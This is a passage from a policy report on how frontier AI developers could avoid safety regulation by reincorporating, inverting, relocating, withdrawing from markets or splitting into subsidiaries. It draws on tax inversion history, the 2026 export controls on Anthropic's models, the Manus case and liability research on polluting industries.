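By CBO's count, inversions first clustered between 1999 and 2002, slowed in 2003 while companies waited for the law, and briefly stopped after it passed. They resumed in 2005 and reached seven in 2012, the most in any year up to then. Congress had therefore closed the cheapest route without removing the reason for leaving. It had also made leaving a bigger decision, because a merger brings in new shareholders, incurs large fees and may leave executives with less control.

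### The Treasury's notices and the Pfizer deals

Ten companies with about $300 billion in assets proposed inversions in the first nine months of 2014. Together they were larger than all 48 companies that had inverted in the previous two decades. More than half of the assets belonged to Pfizer, which wanted to merge with the British drug company AstraZeneca.

In September 2014 the Treasury announced rules against several ways of getting under the 80% line. A company could no longer count a foreign partner's idle financial assets if they made up more than half of the partner's value, or shrink itself by paying an unusually large dividend before the merger. The Treasury also blocked loans that let the new parent use the American company's untaxed foreign profits. A second notice, in November 2015, made it harder to place the new parent in a country where neither company was resident.

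Only four of the ten deals went through, but the notice was not what stopped some of the other six. Pfizer and AstraZeneca had failed to agree terms. Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, decided in August to keep its American tax residence, and its chief executive referred to public and political pressure. Foreign companies later bought three of the six, which had a similar effect on their taxes to an inversion. CBO considers a foreign takeover more likely than an inversion to move economic activity out of the country, so a rule that stops companies from changing their legal home on paper can encourage deals that move actual business abroad.

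Pfizer tried again four days after the second notice, this time with Allergan, an Irish company. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned 56% of the combined company, which put the deal outside section 7874. But Allergan owed much of its size to earlier mergers with American companies. On April 4, 2016 the Treasury issued rules that excluded from the ownership calculation any shares a foreign company had issued to acquire American businesses in the previous three years. Marples and Gravelle report an estimate by Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, that this raised the Pfizer shareholders' stake to roughly 70%. At that level the combined company would still have had a foreign parent but would have lost some of the tax benefits. The Treasury also proposed limits on the loans that inverted groups used to move profits out of the country.

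Pfizer withdrew two days later. It had gone ahead despite the November notice, so its quick withdrawal is the strongest evidence that any single rule stopped a particular deal. Mondaq's *Building the New Berlin Wall* pointed out, however, that the rule looked back only three years, so the companies could have tried again by 2018. Other mergers continued despite the new rules, including Johnson Controls with Tyco and the data company IHS with Markit.

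### How much the rules achieved

| Change in the rules | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Section 7874, 2004 | A first concentrated run of inversions from 1999 to 2002 | A brief stop, then a return in 2005 and seven inversions in 2012 |
| Treasury notice, September 2014 | Ten proposals in nine months, of which four went through | At least 14 proposals by January 2017, of which five went through in 2015 and six in 2016 |
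| Treasury rules, April 2016 | Seven completed inversions in 2015 | Six of the deals proposed since the 2014 notice went through in 2016, counting the whole year |
| Tax law, December 2017 | Foreign acquisitions of American companies already falling | No major inversion reported by July 2021 |

The first three rows use CBO's counts, which are too small to support firm conclusions. After the 2014 notice, proposed inversions fell from about one a month to one every two months. But early 2014 had been exceptional, so some decline was likely anyway, and the number of completed inversions in 2015 equalled the 2012 record. The effect on the size of inverting companies is easier to see, because many of the largest companies had cancelled or delayed their plans by the end of 2014.

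CBO also lists influences unrelated to the rules. Inverting costs shareholders less when share prices are low, as in 2009, and some companies may have hurried to complete deals in 2012 before an expected rise in capital gains tax. Britain became more attractive in 2009, when it stopped taxing most foreign profits. Every American multinational faced the same federal rules at the same time, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They also cannot count the mergers that companies considered and abandoned in private.

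The 2017 tax law changed the incentive to invert. It cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% and abolished the tax on profits brought home, although it added a minimum tax on foreign profits. It also raised the penalties for companies that inverted later. In *Recalling Inversions* (2021), the American Action Forum, a think tank that favoured the law, credits it with the absence of major inversions up to that point.

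The timing suggests the Treasury deserves some of that credit. Marples and Gravelle cite official figures showing that acquisitions of American businesses from Ireland, a favourite destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. Nearly all of that decline came before the tax law passed. But companies may have been waiting for the law. Pfizer's chief executive said in 2017 that large deals were on hold while Congress considered reform.

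Lyon (2020), in *Insights on Trends in U.S. Cross-Border M&A Transactions*, gives a good reason to think the lower tax mattered as well. Some companies came back to the United States, which penalties for leaving cannot explain. Mylan, a drug company that had moved to the Netherlands, chose an American legal home for the company formed by its merger with part of Pfizer, and said tax reform was part of the reason.

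Lyon's broader evidence is less convincing. The value of American companies' foreign acquisitions was 50% higher in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before, which Lyon takes as a sign that the United States had become a better tax home. But a few very large deals can move such a total. Studies described in Dharmapala's survey found that the buyer in a cross-border deal was less likely to be American after the law.

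Dharmapala also reports an earlier study, by Voget, of headquarters relocations between 1997 and 2007. A tax on repatriated profits that was ten percentage points higher was associated with a third more relocations. Companies evidently respond to the size of the reward, but the study does not measure the effect of any particular anti-inversion rule. Wamhoff (2019), in *Legislation to Block Corporate Inversions Is Still Needed*, argues that inversions were still a problem and had only dropped out of the news. The proposals before Congress in 2021 would have treated a merged company as American if the American side's shareholders held more than 50% of it, or if it was managed and controlled mainly in the United States. The second test would have depended on where people run the company rather than on its legal paperwork.

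### What an inverted company could not leave behind

An inverted company usually kept its shares on an American stock exchange. Talley (2015), in *Corporate Inversions and the Unbundling of Regulatory Competition*, explains that most US securities rules apply to every company listed there, wherever it is resident for tax. Some foreign companies qualify for exemptions, but most inverted companies did not because of how their inversions were structured. An inversion therefore ended a company's obligations as a US tax resident but usually left its securities obligations in place.

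Talley argues that this combination encouraged companies to leave. Tax residence and corporate law both followed the place of incorporation, so a company that moved abroad for lower taxes used to lose American corporate governance too. After 2002, Congress put more of the rules on boards, executive pay and financial controls into securities law. An inverted company could then keep those rules, which investors valued, without paying US tax on its worldwide profits. One of Talley's remedies is to tax all listed companies for the benefit of these rules, with an allowance for the US corporate tax they already pay. Companies would then owe the tax for using the American market, and could not avoid it by putting a new foreign parent in place.

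Frontier AI laws already work this way, since their triggers are training a model and offering it in a market. Their basic duties therefore do not need an equivalent of section 7874, but drafters would need one for any duty they tied to incorporation, such as requiring a safety officer only at companies chartered in California. The tax record suggests that developers would look for a way around any percentage threshold in an anti-inversion rule, and that the regulator would have to keep amending the rule.

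### Moving between American states

A company that reincorporates from Delaware to Texas or Nevada changes even less than one that inverts. Its federal tax residence stays the same, because a corporation chartered in any state counts as American. Under the internal affairs rule, the new state's law now governs shareholders' rights and the duties directors owe them.

These changes affect safety only if shareholders enforce the company's safety obligations. If an investor in Larkfield suspected that the directors were ignoring a safety purpose in the company's charter, the investor's right to inspect the board's records and sue over their contents would depend on the new state's law. A reviewer should therefore consider Larkfield's charter duties separately from its statutory duties, which reincorporation does not change.

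### Changing which company signs the contract

A group can also leave every company where it is and change which one deals with the customer. This works if a law's reach depends on which company that is. The reach of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, partly does. It covers personal data that a company handles in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. It also covers companies with no EU establishment when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

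Suppose Larkfield had an Irish subsidiary that signed the contracts with all its users outside the United States and was responsible for their data. EU privacy law would then protect users in Brazil and India. If Larkfield moved the contracts and the responsibility for the data to its Delaware company, those users would probably lose that protection, although they would notice no change in the service. They might keep it if the Irish office still played a real part in handling the data. Users in France would remain covered because they are in the EU.

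The switch would change Larkfield's duties under the EU AI Act much less, because the Act imposes the same duties on American and Irish providers. If the Delaware company had developed the model and sold it in Europe under its own name, it would be the provider regardless of which subsidiary invoiced customers.

### Larkfield under a foreign parent

Larkfield could now copy the original Bermuda model. It would set up Larkfield Holdings in Bermuda, and Larkfield's shareholders would exchange all their shares for shares in the new parent company. The investor with 27% of Larkfield would then have 27% of the parent. The Delaware company would remain in San Francisco with the same staff, models and customers.

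The move would not even work as a tax inversion. The old shareholders own 100% of the new parent and the group has no business in Bermuda, so section 7874 would treat Larkfield Holdings as an American company.

The Delaware company would still be a large frontier developer under California law, because the share exchange changes neither its training record nor its revenue. Larkfield could redirect customers' payments to the parent, but the parent's revenue would also count because the parent would be an affiliate.

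New York's RAISE Act would still cover the model because customers in the state use it. Adding a new parent company probably would not keep the 27% investor out of the state's ownership filings either, because a person can have a beneficial interest through a holding company.

Larkfield would still be placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. If the Delaware company remained the provider, it would still be outside the EU after the exchange and would still need an authorised representative, even with an Irish parent.

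The results could change if Larkfield moved more than shares. In some inversions, the American company also transfers assets to the new parent. If Larkfield Holdings took over the finished model, it would own a frontier model without having trained one. That would raise the same doubt about who must report incidents as a transfer to a sister company would. If Larkfield Holdings hired a team in Bermuda to train the next model, Larkfield would be moving the work too, and would need the chips, power and researchers to do it.

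A foreign parent could also make penalties harder to collect. Inverted groups used loans and interest payments to move profits out of their American subsidiaries, and Larkfield could move its cash the same way. The Delaware company would have the same duties but less money to pay a fine. This would hardly matter for a company with $2 billion in revenue when New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million. It would matter more under a law with much larger fines, or one that made developers pay for the damage their models caused.

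## Moving the work: whether a frontier developer could leave

A foreign parent would change little for Larkfield because the same people would keep training models in San Francisco. To really leave, a developer has to consider its chips, staff, model weights, money and customers. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A developer can copy them in hours, but a large data centre takes years to build. How much a developer has to move depends on what it wants to leave.

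| | Leaving California | Leaving the United States | Withdrawing from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can stay where they are | Shipping them abroad is an export | Can stay where they are |
| Staff | Researchers have to relocate | Researchers have to emigrate | No change |
| Weights | Move freely between states | Sending them abroad is an export, which the government can restrict | The developer stops offering the model |
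| Money | No change | Washington may be able to freeze it | Lost sales |
| Customers | Can stay | Can stay if Washington allows it | Given up |

### Leaving a state

Larkfield could leave California without anyone's permission. OpenAI has less freedom, because it told the state's attorney general in 2025 that it would stay. Larkfield's main difficulty would be keeping its staff. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers who did not want to live in Texas could take jobs with Larkfield's rivals. Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023.

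It is unclear how much Larkfield would gain by moving. Its past training would still make it a frontier developer under SB 53. But because the act has no scope clause, Larkfield could argue that California does not regulate what a Texas company does in Texas. The attorney general would reply that Larkfield still offers its model to Californians, and that releasing it to them without the required report is conduct in California. That reply is weaker for duties that don't involve customers, such as submitting risk assessments to the state for models that Larkfield uses only internally.

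After leaving California, Larkfield would still be bound by New York's RAISE Act because it has customers there, and that law's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's. Its employees could lose more, because those who moved to Texas would probably no longer have SB 53's protection against retaliation, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

### Whether Washington could block a departure

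Leaving the country is much harder. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by Redwood Research in February 2026, Anders Woodruff argued that the executive branch could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. Woodruff reasoned that a company that wanted to end the US government's leverage over it could not keep renting American data centres, so it would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

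Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten without Congress. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. A frontier developer could not move its chips secretly, because it would need to move millions and smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.

The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A developer that left all its chips behind would still have to deal with foreign banks, landlords and suppliers, so the government could block those deals. Breaking either set of rules is a crime.

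Woodruff thinks a company that abandoned its American assets and started again abroad would lose its competitive position unless it was far ahead of everyone else. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Chip manufacturers abroad depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply replacement chips. Nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would avoid a company under sanctions.

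Finally, Woodruff expects that a frontier developer's departure would alarm the public and officials, and that the president would act even if the company were moving to an ally. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and both parties have supported restrictions on chip sales.

### Objections to the argument

Readers of the essay objected that Washington had been lenient about chips, allowing sales to China while American companies built data centres in the Middle East. Woodruff replies that those exports differ from a departure because they earn profits for American companies and make other countries reliant on American technology, and because the government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

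The point about reversibility is the most convincing. The point about profits is weaker, because a developer that moved to France would still want to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would lobby to sell them. The US government has also become stricter about chip exports since the essay appeared. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced licence requirements for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

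A developer does not need to own data centres, so it could move its headquarters and researchers to Europe and go on renting computing power in Virginia, but the US government could still cut off its access. Writing about Europe's hopes of attracting AI companies, *The Recursive*, a European technology publication, similarly argues that a company can move its offices and legal headquarters but remain dependent on American cloud providers and chips.

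The essay's argument about emergency powers is weaker. The threat has to come from abroad, and an American company that wants to leave is not obviously a foreign threat. Woodruff argues that courts have read this requirement broadly and that it would probably cover frontier AI passing out of American control. The essay distinguishes a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs, which might suggest that judges have become less accommodating, on the ground that tariffs are taxes rather than outright restrictions. That distinction is sound, since the act expressly allows the president to block transactions, but it does not settle whether a court would accept that there was an emergency.

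Staff are the hardest asset to keep in the country. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, which has bought American chips without objection from the US government. Woodruff accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with the companies they left. Financing would also be a problem, since venture investment in 2025 was about $58 billion in Europe, compared with about $340 billion in the United States, according to Crunchbase.

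### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Four months after the essay, the Commerce Department used export controls against a frontier developer. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that day.

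On June 26, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. On June 30, after a review of the security concerns, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

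The episode supports the claim that the executive can act quickly and alone. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Anthropic was not trying to leave, and it complied within hours, so the episode did not test the emergency powers or show how the government would respond to a company that resisted.

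Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown also points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such use, which suggests that it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

These doubts would not help a departing developer much, because they mostly concern access to a model that stays on American servers. A departing developer would have to take the model's weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers "the cleanest fit" for export controls. No general rule requires a licence to export them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required one, but Commerce never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. After the June letter, though,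 a developer cannot assume that the lack of a general rule leaves it free to send its weights abroad.

Enforcement is a separate problem. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and weights have none. This matters more when a thief takes the weights than when a company moves them. If Larkfield opened in Paris and sold the same model it had been selling from San Francisco, the government would know that the weights had left.

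### Gradual moves and the government's motives

A developer could also leave slowly. Larkfield might rent a little more of its computing power abroad each year, hire its new researchers there, and move its headquarters last. Woodruff expects the government to resist this too, and thinks the company would still find it hard to do without American banks and cloud providers. But the political argument is weaker for a slow move, because no single event would alarm the public. A Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but it has been dropped.

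The November 2026 rule makes the final step harder. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the shipments are reported. Larkfield could therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia while it remained American. If it then moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose the exemption and need licences for further chips. The government would also see from the reports how much capacity Larkfield was building in those countries.

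Whether the government would use these powers for safety is less certain. The stated reason for the June order was a safety concern, namely that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. S&P Global reports that Commerce's export-control chief, Kessler, told members of Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". Anthropic said the technique had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities and that other companies' models could find them too. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models, and the defence secretary, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

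An export control is also a poor safety measure because it restricts who may use a model regardless of how dangerous it is. Under the June order, an American could still have exploited the same weakness if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. The powers in Woodruff's argument are better suited to keeping a valuable company in the country than to making it safer.

The argument offers only limited reassurance to someone worried about avoidance, because the duties Larkfield might want to escape come from state laws that the White House has urged Congress to override. A president could stop Larkfield from leaving and still support removing those duties.

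### Manus and the Austrian proposal

The AI company Manus left China, and its case shows that a government may act even after a company moves. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After a $75 million funding round in 2025 led by the American investor Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated the parent in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

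Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, and the country's planning agency later ordered Meta, on national security grounds, to undo the purchase. Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), but gave way. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back.

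On August 11 Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some of the data that users had created since the purchase. By early September its founders were running it, but its ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about Tencent, a Chinese technology group, becoming Manus's largest shareholder.

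China did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore. It intervened when an American company bought Manus, by which time the company's offices, staff and legal home had all changed. A developer that leaves may therefore still face intervention from its old government, especially if it later needs to sell itself or raise money. Moving would be harder for an American frontier developer than it was for Manus, which built its agent on other companies' models and had no large stock of chips to move.

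Austria has meanwhile tried to bring Anthropic to Europe. In a letter released on June 28, 2026, while the American controls on Anthropic were in force, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". The letter offered legal certainty, market access and capital but did not explain how the move could happen, and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Until the United States lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to take Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to Europe.

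If Larkfield tried to leave the United States, it would risk losing its chips, its weights, its American bank accounts and its access to American investors. It could keep most of these by leaving its data centres and finances where they were, but it would then remain subject to US government power. It would also still have the duties that depend on its customers in New York and the EU. At best, it could argue that California's law, and the parts of Illinois's law without territorial wording, no longer applied, and any state that tried to collect a fine would face some practical difficulty.

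### Withdrawing from the EU

A developer can withdraw from a market without moving anything, and it can withdraw only some of its models. The EU AI Act's duties apply to each model separately, so a company can withhold its newest model from Europe and keep selling older ones there.

Technology companies have often delayed or withheld AI products in the EU:

| Product | What the company did | Outcome |
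|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Left the EU out of a wide international launch in May 2023; Ireland's privacy regulator then asked for more information | Available in the EU from July 2023 |
| Apple Intelligence | Announced a delay in June 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them, citing unpredictable regulation | The Llama 3.2 licence of September 2024 excluded people and companies based in the EU |

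Google and Apple released their products in Europe months late. The three cases show that a company can withhold one product without giving up its European business. Meta's licence even let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the withheld models. None of the cases is good evidence about safety duties, because the disputes mainly concerned privacy and competition law and began before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

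Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, a developer that wants to keep a model off the EU market should clearly exclude it, including from other companies' products meant for sale there. If a customer builds the model into such a product anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider. Larkfield would therefore have to change its contracts as well as block European users from its website.

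Suppose EU customers bring in a fifth of Larkfield's $2 billion in revenue. Leaving the EU entirely would cost the company $400 million a year and end its EU duties for future models. Its US duties would not change, because with $1.6 billion in revenue it would still be a large frontier developer. Withholding only its newest model from the EU would cost less at first, but European customers who wanted the best model might switch to a competitor.

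Customers and governments also react when they lose access to a model. Europe lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the American order, not by Anthropic's choice. The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Austria's invitation followed two weeks later.

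### Evidence from polluting industries

Economists have long studied whether strict environmental rules drive factories to places with weaker rules, called pollution havens. Strict rules do have this effect, but its size depends on the industry and on how far the factory would have to move.

Moves within a country appear to be the easiest. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) compared American counties that faced stricter rules under the Clean Air Act with those that did not. Between 1972 and 1987, the counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. This figure overstates the national loss, because some of the jobs moved to the comparison counties, but it suggests that a state that regulates alone could lose jobs to other states.

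Companies also shifted some work abroad. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the same law led the multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, though they did not leave the United States. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. In the 20 industries where regulation raised costs most, they attribute to regulation an increase in net imports equal to more than half the total growth in trade.

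*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that pollution control was a small part of most industries' costs and had no clear relationship with trade. The industries with the highest pollution control costs tended to be the hardest to move.

A frontier AI developer's software is easier to move than any factory's product, but its data centres are about as hard to move as a steelworks. A developer that rents data centres can relocate more easily, by letting a contract in Virginia expire and signing one in Norway, if it can find enough chips there. The Clean Air Act studies may therefore understate how easily a developer could shift its next training run, though AI developers also face export controls on chips and weights, which have no real counterpart in the history of polluting industries.

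The laws also differ in where they apply. A steelmaker that moves to Mexico can sell its steel in Texas without meeting American air-quality rules, because those rules apply where the steel is made. A developer that trains a model in Norway and sells it in New York or the EU still has to meet New York's or the EU's safety duties. The incentive to relocate is therefore strongest under a law like California's, which depends on training and has no clause covering models used in the state. California could remove much of that incentive by adding such a clause, as New York has done.

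## Splitting the company: subsidiaries, spin-offs and licensing deals

A developer can split into two companies while keeping its chips and researchers where they are. The company that trains the models may then fall below a legal threshold, such as the $500 million in revenue set by the state laws, or the risky work may end up in a company with too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Frontier AI laws are too new for developers to have tested their thresholds this way. But chemical, oil and healthcare companies have tried for decades to separate their money from their liabilities, and their record shows when this works.

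### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a person or company "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether they cause $30,000 of harm or $100,000, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm exceeds what they own. A judgment-proof company may therefore take on work it should have left alone and spend too little on making that work safe. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

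In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident would cause harm *h*, society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. But a company with assets *y*, worth less than *h*, can lose only *y*. If it must pay whenever it causes harm, and cares only about its average costs, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. It gains less than society does from preventing an accident, so it spends less on care than would be best for society, and nothing if its assets are low enough.

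Suppose Larkfield forms a subsidiary to train a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $50 million safety programme would halve that chance. The programme would cut expected harm by $100 million, so it is worth buying. Whether the subsidiary would buy it depends on its assets and the liability rule.

| Subsidiary's assets | Expected saving if it must pay for any harm (strict liability) | Expected saving if it pays only when careless (negligence) | Would it buy the programme? |
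|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 million | $4 million | No |
| $3 billion | $30 million | $60 million | Only under negligence |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Yes |

A negligence rule gives the subsidiary a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. However, the rule works only if courts can tell what proper care is, and they have little experience judging that for frontier models.

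The subsidiary would also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover harm they would never have had to pay for.

### What hazardous industries did

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies divide themselves to avoid liability. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, a delay that gives a company time to hand the work to someone else before claims arrive. Using data on small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries.

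The pattern fits the theory, but entry figures cannot show whether a small company doing dangerous work was spun off by a large one or founded by specialists who saw an opportunity. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compared American states with different liability rules for toxic pollution, found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number. It also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of accidental releases, so liability still worked to some extent even though some firms were partly sheltered from it.

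Better evidence comes from a Supreme Court decision that changed what parent companies owed. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owner or operator of a toxic site must pay to clean it up. In 1965 CPC International set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan, and in 1972 it sold the subsidiary. State officials later found thousands of leaking drums of waste at the plant. By the time the federal government sued CPC for the cleanup cost in 1989, the subsidiary no longer existed.

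The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that controlling a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent company liable. Justice Souter wrote in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that a court can still hold the parent liable if it disregards the separation between the companies, usually because of fraud ("piercing the veil"), or finds that the parent itself ran the polluting facility. Sharing directors with the subsidiary is not enough, because courts presume that these directors act for the subsidiary when they do its business. But an employee of the parent, CPC, who held no position at the subsidiary had played a prominent part in managing the plant's toxic risks, so the court sent the case back for lower courts to decide whether CPC had operated the plant through this employee.

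Before the ruling, federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it, while others already followed the narrower rule. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference as a natural experiment. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection, and the rest were in regions where it changed little. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Akey and Appel compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two kinds of region.

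In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and processes that would have reduced pollution, but did not noticeably increase production or hiring. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

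This is good evidence that companies respond to the legal separation itself, since the plants did not choose when or where the rule would change. The effect was modest, perhaps because other laws still regulated how working plants disposed of waste. Fewer such laws apply to AI developers. If they responded the same way, they would train as many models as before but spend less on testing and securing them.

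Companies may also place dangerous work where it is hardest to trace to the parent. Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 sites owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that the dirtiest sites were mostly far down the corporate hierarchy, and that each extra layer was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Groups headquartered in states with strict environmental rules kept more layers between the parent and its polluting sites. These are associations, and a group may have other reasons for its structure, such as buying a polluting company that already had subsidiaries.

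### Spin-offs and the Tronox settlement

A parent that keeps a subsidiary still loses its investment if the subsidiary fails. In a spin-off, the shares go to the parent's shareholders, so the parent no longer has that money at stake. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Larcker, Tayan and Baker, 2020) explains that the parent has wide discretion over which debts and legal claims the new company takes. The new company must be solvent at the time of the spin-off, with assets worth more than its liabilities, and the parent usually obtains an outside firm's opinion to show this. But a legal claim can appear in the accounts at zero if nobody can reasonably estimate what it will cost.

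| Spin-off | Estimate at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Solutia, from Monsanto, 1997 | $150 million for legal and environmental claims, and perhaps $70 million more for closing sites | Solutia went bankrupt in 2003; Monsanto set aside $600 million for its liabilities and invested another $250 million in it |
| Tronox, from Kerr-McGee, completed in 2006 | $239 million for environmental claims | Tronox went bankrupt in 2009; Kerr-McGee's new owner paid $5.15 billion |
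| Chemours, from DuPont, 2015 | About a fifth of the $2.5 billion in environmental claims that Chemours later disclosed | Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, and the judge sent the dispute to arbitration |

Kerr-McGee had an oil and gas business worth billions of dollars and 85 years of pollution from other work, including uranium mining and wood treatment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*, Kerr-McGee created a new company and moved the oil and gas assets into it in 2002 and 2005. It left the environmental liabilities in the old company, which it renamed Tronox and spun off.

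Larcker and colleagues report signs that the official estimate was too low. Before the spin-off, a group of investors offered $1.2 billion for Tronox without its environmental liabilities but only $300 million with them. According to the lawsuit that followed, the firm that vouched for Tronox's solvency got its figures on possible claims from Tronox's own officers. Three months after the spin-off, the oil company Anadarko agreed to buy Kerr-McGee for $16 billion.

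Under fraudulent conveyance law, creditors can recover assets that a debtor moved out of their reach. In December 2013 a bankruptcy judge found that Kerr-McGee had meant to hinder or delay its creditors and had moved the assets for less than they were worth. Anadarko settled for $5.15 billion, including about $4.4 billion for environmental clean-up and claims. The settlement took effect in January 2015, according to the EPA's *Settlement Documents*, almost nine years after the spin-off.

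The Tronox case should worry a company that plans to leave its debts in a shell, but the precedent would protect the public less well against a frontier developer. Kerr-McGee's pollution was already in the ground, and investors could estimate its cost. A developer that spun off its research might not have harmed anyone yet, and an accountant could hardly estimate the cost of a catastrophe that may never happen. DuPont's accountants did not value some of the claims over a chemical used in Teflon because, according to Chemours, the claims were "so volatile and potentially huge". Larcker and colleagues also note that creditors can typically challenge only transfers made within about the past four years, whereas a model may be in use for longer than that before it causes serious harm.

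Fraudulent conveyance law also protects only people who are owed money. A state could use it to collect a fine or the cost of a clean-up, but not to make a spun-off company publish a safety framework that the law no longer requires of it.

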